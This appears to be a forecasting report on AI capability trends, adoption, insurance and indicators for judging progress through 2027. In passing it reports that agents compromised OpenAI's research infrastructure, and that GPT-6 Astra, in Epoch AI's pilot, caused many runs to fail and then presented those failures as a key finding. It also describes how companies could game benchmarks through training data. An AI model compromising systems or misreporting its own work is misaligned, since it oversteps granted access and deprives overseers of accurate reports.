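If the 2026 pace lasts, the trend suggests that AI will be able to do programming or similar technical work that takes a specialist a week, with 80% success, in the second half of 2028. If the pace falls back to a doubling every seven months, the estimate moves to 2030 or early 2031.

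### A second measure of the pace

Any date depends on how fast AI keeps improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful check on METR's growth rate because it doesn't rely on how long tasks take people. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. When the leading models all score near the maximum on an easy benchmark, harder ones can still separate them. According to *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best.

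Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, which would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. That pace is a little slower than METR's latest figure and much faster than its original figure of one doubling every seven months.

A high score doesn't mean a model is ready for a job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index are among those that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. The single number also hides differences between fields. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index and 164 on software engineering. That six-point gap is about five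 months of progress at 14 points a year.

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. The speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. That is a reason to use the slower rates for office work, where there is also less data on how fast AI is improving.

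### METR's study of Anthropic

If AI helps build better AI, growth could speed up further. The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026. Four METR researchers examined scores of unreleased models, records of computing use and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a year brings about as much progress as two years did before. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released.

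METR credits most of the acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, and staff interviews were consistent with a large effect from AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet do much research by itself.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on other tasks. METR also thinks that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking the argument. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation.

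The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer another explanation. Naam reports that in their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and that they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in training compute. Spending also covers experiments, data, staff and running agents, and the cost of running agents could be counted as higher spending in one analysis and as AI's help in the other.

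The distinction between bigger budgets and help from AI matters for forecasts because a company can't double its budget every year for long, whereas help from AI could grow as the models improve.

Anthropic may also have been catching up, a possibility Benjamin Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* when the company's results jumped earlier in 2026. A laboratory that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while, even if the leaders don't speed up. Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have made one unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future gains forward without raising the long-term rate of progress.

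OpenAI's figures fit the more cautious explanations better. On its internal version of the Epoch index, its leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured for the whole field. The periods and indexes differ, but if AI's help had already doubled the pace everywhere, the gap would probably be bigger.

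Dividing METR's 3.6-month doubling time by 1.9 would count much of the same acceleration twice, because that figure is based on recent models from companies that were already using AI in their research.

### If the pace changes

The dates would move if the pace changed again. Suppose the 80% horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, and the rate of doubling gradually doubles over each year. The first year would then bring 4.8 doublings. Getting from 16 minutes to 40 hours requires 7.2 doublings, which would take 16 months instead of 26, moving the date from December 2028 to February 2028.

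If the rate of doubling instead halves over each year, the first year brings 2.4 doublings, the second 1.2 and the third 0.6. The total never exceeds 4.8, so the horizon estimated from field records levels off at about 7.5 hours and never reaches 40. The horizon on METR's tasks, which starts at nearly 7 hours, would still reach 40, but in 13 months instead of nine. A slowdown therefore affects a forecast from field records much more than one from benchmarks.

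METR saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, computing power for experiments, data or better algorithms would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. The 12-month period also covers only the two earliest dates in the table above.

OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. Agents can write experiments faster, but the experiments still need chips to run. The parts of research that AI is worst at will also take up more of researchers' time, much as code review does for programmers.

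People's ideas may be one of those parts. OpenAI's staff credited the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to humans. Specialists in safety and later-stage training credited people with all of them, while some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex. One of the specialists still thought he was the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

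Companies or governments could also slow AI progress on purpose. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

Later, in August, new security rules there cut the computing power for training experiments with Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A limit on a single model may therefore delay progress much less than the size of the cut suggests, though a limit on all models could stop the doublings for as long as it lasts.

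### Whether language models need a new ingredient

Some sceptics expect the trend to end because they think language models lack something that dependable work requires, and that more computing power and more of the current kind of training won't provide it. In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy put AGI a decade away and named continual learning as one missing ability. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from a job the way an employee does.

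A human analyst who writes a manager's monthly report on Portugal knows by the sixth month which dealer inflates his prices, which table the director always skips and why the company gave up on Spain. The model starts each month without that knowledge, like the newcomers METR compares it with. A longer time horizon on newcomers' work may therefore not bring AI much closer to what the analyst knows.

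If recent gains came largely from code interpreters and checking programs, as Gary Marcus suggests, they may continue only where someone can build such a tool.

OpenAI has published figures that partly support the sceptics. They show its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that teaches the models to reason. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning models rather than from better text prediction.

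The best reply, from the same history, is that companies found a new ingredient, reasoning, while the critics were saying one was needed, and progress on Epoch AI's measures of mathematics and programming sped up when it arrived. First-stage training has also started to improve again, beginning with GPT-5.3. However, Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a result of how the improvement was measured, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on little text.

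Developers also have partial substitutes for continual learning. An agent can keep notes and read them at the start of each session, so the manager could have it record what it learned about the dealer. But someone has to notice what is worth recording, and models make more mistakes as the notes get longer.

The sceptics' position is hard to turn into a date because nobody can predict when a discovery will happen. It does suggest that forecasts are weakest for work that depends on months of experience in one company, because there is no trend to extend as there is in programming. Trends in programming can probably continue for a year or two without a new idea, as they have throughout 2026.

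### Forecasts from other methods

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens and colleagues at MIT measured AI's success rate instead of using time horizons. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and had people who do those jobs evaluate AI's output more than 17,000 times. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect AI to succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029.

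A quick check gives a similar result. The log-odds of success rose from 0 to 0.62 in 15 months. At that rate, they would reach 2.48 after another 45 months, in mid-2029, which is a success rate of 92%.

This is probably the most relevant forecast for ordinary office work, because it covers many occupations and the judges know the jobs. But success here means only work of minimally sufficient quality. The same researchers expect near-perfect success, or similar success at a higher quality, to take several more years. So 2029 is an early date for a manager who wants a report she would be proud to forward.

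Expert forecasts can also be turned into a date. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach 40 hours in early 2029. Horizons have since grown faster than that, so the same method would now give an earlier date.

The AI Futures Project's model instead estimates when AI will take over programming and then the rest of AI research, and it accounts for better AI speeding up that research. In November 2026 its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly reach near-full automation by the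 end of the year.

Of the serious forecasts, these give the earliest dates and depend most on the feedback continuing to strengthen. Mother Jones notes that many of the premises are hotly contested, and that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years, not a few months. If Kokotajlo is right, AI research would be the first field to reach a high level of delegation, and the trends behind every other forecast here would soon be outdated. If he is wrong by a few years, the calculation from field records would be a better guide.

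OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. Projecting from the company's own records at the fast pace gives a date nine months later, so OpenAI either expects faster progress or has an easier target in mind. Its loose definition of the research intern is evidence for the easier target.

### Adding time for adoption

Companies don't necessarily start using a model for a job as soon as it can do it. After Mythos Preview reached 16 hours on METR's chart, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand control to AI.

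Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan develop the idea furthest, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They still call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on work that can be checked and on open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told reporters he wasn't surprised when METR's November tests found models weak at tasks that need judgement.

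At the electric-bicycle company, the delay would come from deciding who is responsible for a wrong figure in the report, giving the agent permission to open the system that holds the price data, and waiting a few months for the finance director to see enough results to trust them. A better model doesn't resolve any of these problems, although it may make people more eager to try. The flat company results of 2025 are consistent with this account, as is the small rise in software releases compared with the much larger rise in new code.

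Adoption can be very fast when a tool saves people effort and they can start using it without asking permission. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's AI research to leading about a quarter of it within months, and OpenAI's lawyers took up Codex just as quickly. New companies can also organise themselves around agents from the start, which leaves older competitors less time to decide whether to adopt them. Anthropic and OpenAI both build AI, so their adoption delays are closer to the minimum than to the average.

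How much time to add depends on the level of use. For drafting, and for supervised delegation by someone who already works with agents, a few months is probably enough, because one person can try a new model the week it comes out and stop if the results are bad. A company that has to change its approvals, data access and staff training will more likely need a year or two. The finance chiefs' figures suggest a lag of about one year between productivity gains and revenue, and those gains came mostly from simpler tools.

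These delays can overlap with the wait for better models. A firm that spends 2027 learning to check agents' work on two-hour jobs will have most of the necessary habits when agents can do 40-hour ones, while a firm that waits for better models will only then start learning. If agents can do a specialist's week of technical work 80% of the time by the end of 2028, the first firm might be delegating such jobs routinely in early 2029, and the second in 2030 or later.

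No calculation here gives a useful date for delegating work to AI unattended when mistakes are expensive. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is far too unreliable to order €400,000 worth of bicycles, and the curves that predict higher success rates disagree by a factor of ten or more. The company would need its own record of hundreds of checked orders. At one order a month that would take decades, so to get an answer sooner it would have to test the agent on past orders or join with other firms.

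## Choosing indicators and reading them

Until the bicycle company has enough checked orders of its own, it has to rely on published figures. Many of the most quoted of these figures would keep rising even if AI stopped improving.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is useful for revising a forecast only if it would change when AI stopped improving. If AI companies released no better models after today, user numbers and spending would probably keep growing for years, because many firms haven't adopted the tools that already exist, but METR's time horizons would be flat within months.

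An indicator should also measure finished work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks and graded the results as it would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

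An indicator should also be hard to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an AI company can pay data vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge for more training tasks like the ones in a test. All three vendors also make tests of paid work. Scale AI co-developed the Remote Labor Index, Mercor built APEX-Agents and Surge AI runs DAYJOB. This overlap is a reason to prefer tests whose tasks stay private, though it isn't evidence of cheating.

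Finally, someone with nothing to gain should publish the figure regularly, but few publishers meet this test. METR gets free computing credits from AI companies, and Princeton University's reliability team thanks OpenAI and Google for theirs. OpenAI grades its own agents, and it changed its method between its two reports. The US Census Bureau has no stake and publishes every two weeks, but it asks only whether firms use AI. No indicator passes all four tests, so it is worth following several. A company's unflattering figure about its own product also deserves more trust than a flattering one.

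### Business use, users and revenue

*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts the share of American firms using AI at 17% to 20% between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. This share can't be compared with older ones because the bureau widened its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

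The share also depends on whether one counts firms that use AI, the workers they employ, or the people who use it themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably work for firms that would report not using AI.

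The share of firms that expect to be using AI within six months has become a fair guide to actual adoption. According to TechInformed, a government working paper compared what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were.

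None of this shows what firms get from AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 economy-wide series for signs that AI is transforming the economy. As of May, seven of them showed no such signs.

User totals mostly measure lookup and drafting. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with more than 800 million using ChatGPT a year earlier. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million. The two companies' totals aren't comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts in every monthly total but in few weekly ones. The share of OpenAI's active users at outside organisations who use its agent, Codex, is more relevant. It rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

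Revenue is a useful indicator because customers had to decide the product was worth paying for. But AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which is typically one month's sales multiplied by twelve, and they don't all count sales the same way. In September, media reports put OpenAI's figure at $70 billion. In October, the Financial Times reported that it was close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

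There are two explanations for the missing $20 billion. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher number included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make it comparable with Anthropic's figure. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* says investors took $40 billion for August and added the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about, which gives $68 billion. Anthropic reported $65 billion at the end of July, so which company looks larger could depend on the accounting method.

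The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although the company says it is growing rapidly. Two months of flat revenue are weak evidence about whether AI is becoming more useful. Customers may have moved to Anthropic, and the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, so the same spending can buy much more work.

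### Why spending and tokens show use, not usefulness

Token use can rise without more work getting done, since an agent that fails a task five times uses about five times as many tokens as one that fails once. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agent output was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*. Infobae reported that agents' working time per researcher was 11 times higher in October than in May. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished alone only doubled between March and October.

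Much of the extra use may be worthwhile, since researchers are trying things they wouldn't have tried before. But eWeek notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time as human time produces 3.1 times the scientific output. OpenAI says that measures such as the amount of code written are easy to gather but hard to interpret. Its researchers don't pay for the agents, so the list price of their use doesn't show its value the way a customer's bill would.

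### When someone else accepts the risk

If insurance against agents' mistakes became widespread, that would be some of the best evidence that it is safe enough to let agents work unattended. An insurer has to estimate how often the mistakes happen and loses money if it is wrong, whereas a user who trusts an agent may just be careless.

So far, insurers have mostly moved the other way. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, which lawyers call "silent AI" cover. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard clauses, in force since January 2026, that let insurers exclude injury, damage and defamation caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November such exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover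 professional mistakes. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

Companies can face claims over their AI's errors, some of them large. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results described a lawsuit against Wolf River that didn't exist. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot made up.

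But insurers might exclude AI from their policies even if it rarely makes mistakes, because one flaw could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $17 million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the $1 billion year could bankrupt the insurer. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was more worried about one faulty model causing claims everywhere at once.

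A few insurers do sell cover. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes a policy developed by the startup Armilla that pays legal fees and compensation only if the chatbot performs far below expectations, so the customer still pays for ordinary errors. Fortune (2025) reported that another startup, AIUC, combines a technical standard and independent audits with insurance priced by how safe the agent proves to be. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, got a policy based on that standard after more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*.

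An insurance policy's conditions matter as much as its existence. Underwriters now ask for test results and how people check the AI's work. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), a lawyer explains that an insurer can later treat these answers as promises and use them to deny a claim. A company that promised human checks and then dropped them to save time might be uninsured. Many companies couldn't supply good evidence anyway. In a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, only 18% of organisations measured AI mistakes, according to Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'*.

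Some professional rules are starting to allow less checking of AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) lets the amount of review depend on the tool and the task, but lawyers remain responsible for the result. Politico reported that Utah went further in January 2026 with a pilot in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Finding no mistakes would suggest an error rate below about 1.2% (3/250), which is reassuring for most renewals but doesn't prove that dangerous errors are rare.

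Another indicator is whether companies bring people back after handing their work to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant. That year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had made after introducing a voice bot, and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. Both cases involved older models. Companies also rarely announce replacements that work, so a count of reversals would need to be compared with a count of successful replacements.

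### Thresholds for the end of 2027

The thresholds below are this report's own, and no publisher uses them. "On schedule" means roughly that the 2026 pace continues. At that pace, AI would first be able to do a specialist's week of technical work, with 80% success, in the second half of 2028. "Behind schedule" means about half that pace or less, which moves the date to 2030 or later. Readings between these two levels suggest a date somewhere between those two.

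OpenAI's records imply an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026. Fourteen months later, it would be about 4 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, or 64 minutes if it doubles every seven. But an 80% horizon is a poor indicator to track directly. METR (2026) warns that its 80% horizon isn't fully independent of its 50% horizon, because one curve fits both, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. The line through OpenAI's figures has the same weakness.

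A success rate that OpenAI publishes is safer to follow. With October's slope, an 80% horizon of 4 hours implies about 76% unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours, and an 80% horizon of 64 minutes implies about 57%. If people rescue half of the remaining tasks, 14% of successes would have needed an intervention in the first case (12 out of 88) and 27% in the second.

METR's longest 50% horizon, 27 hours in November, would grow to about 330 hours at the fast pace and 98 hours at the slow one. The share of Google's code changes that are wholly delegated would reach 38% if its log-odds kept rising as they did from April to September, or 22% at half that pace.

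The same method would project a rise in the best score on the Remote Labor Index from 41.3% to about 95%. That is too demanding, because part of the past year's gain came from bigger budgets and better software, changes that may not be repeated. The table therefore uses half and a quarter of that pace. For the Census survey, it extends the rise from 18% to 21% in a straight line, and for revenue it uses the near-tripling in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

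The thresholds for Princeton's reliability score, Epoch AI's tasks and insurance are judgements, because none of the three has a steady trend to extrapolate. The reliability threshold is met when the best agent's distance from a perfect score halves.

| Indicator and latest reading | Publisher | On schedule by end of 2027 | Behind schedule | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on 4–8-hour tasks: 35%, with an implied 80% horizon of 16 minutes | OpenAI | 76% (4 hours) | 57% or less (about 1 hour) | Staff change what they delegate |
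| Successful 4–8-hour tasks that needed an intervention: over half | OpenAI | 14% or less | 27% or more | A ten-second correction counts the same as an hour's |
| Longest 50% time horizon: 27 hours | METR | 330 hours | 98 hours or less | Self-contained tasks, timed on newcomers |
| Best reliability score over repeated runs: 0.87 | Princeton University | 0.93 | 0.90 or less | Consistent failure also raises the score |
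| Freelance projects a client would accept: 41.3% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 80% | 60% or less | Bigger budgets raise it without better models |
| Epoch AI's own tasks: none of six models meets the staff standard | Epoch AI | Standard met in at least two of five categories | Met in none | Epoch AI removes tasks that AI masters |
| Code changes with no human editing: 11.9% | Google DeepMind | 38% | 22% or less | People still review every change |
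| American firms using AI: just over 21% | U.S. Census Bureau | 33% | 27% or less | One light use counts as much as a thousand agents |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue: about $50 billion | OpenAI, through investors and the press | $200 billion | $100 billion or less | Accounting methods, price cuts and rivals |
| Insurance for agents' mistakes: a few specialist policies | Insurers | Several large insurers cover work that nobody checks | Exclusions become standard | Insurers also fear many claims at once |

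No row measures the share of output that people use unchecked. Google's figure comes closest, but it doesn't account for the review before release. A company can measure its own share by recording, for a sample of agents' work, whether anyone opened the result before using it. A high share is a good sign only if the company also finds few mistakes later, because tired or careless staff would raise it too.

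The Epoch AI row shows why a flat score doesn't always mean a lack of progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average score on the remaining tasks could stay near 65% while agents take over more of the work.

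### Conflicting indicators for software developers

Suppose a manager has eight developers maintaining her company's billing system, and in December 2026 she has to decide how much of their work to give to agents. She reads that agents can do 27-hour tasks, that they are dependable only on 16-minute ones, that AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, and that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Her insurer has just excluded mistakes made by AI from its coverage.

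Two of these figures don't bear on her decision. The 75% mostly measures drafting. The 1.9 measures how fast models improve, and models can improve twice as fast as before and still fail most half-day jobs. That rate might affect her plans for 2028, but it is too uncertain for detailed planning. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that an estimate published only six weeks earlier was "at least" 1.5.

The first two figures conflict much less than they seem to, because the 27 hours are a newcomer's time at 50% success and the 16 minutes are probably closer to a specialist's time at 80%.

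The kind of work then matters more than its length. At OpenAI, agents working without help finished 43% of research infrastructure tasks, but only 25% of tasks involving code for serving models to users. If instructing the agent and checking its work takes 35 minutes, as in the earlier example, delegating a two-hour job saves about 17 minutes on average at a 43% success rate and loses 5 minutes at 25%. She might therefore hand over internal tools and test programs, but keep the code that calculates customers' bills. Agents could still investigate faults in the billing code without changing it, since answering technical questions is among the things they do best.

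The insurer's exclusion doesn't change how often agents succeed, but it means the company pays for any wrong bill. A developer should review every change to the billing code, even if next year's agents get 95% of them right.

She can settle much of the remaining doubt by testing each new model on 50 of her team's past jobs. On 50 jobs, a measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so she would notice a rise from 40% to 80% but not one from 75% to 80%. If METR's time horizon quadruples by next autumn and agents still finish only 40% of her team's jobs, she should rely on her own result.
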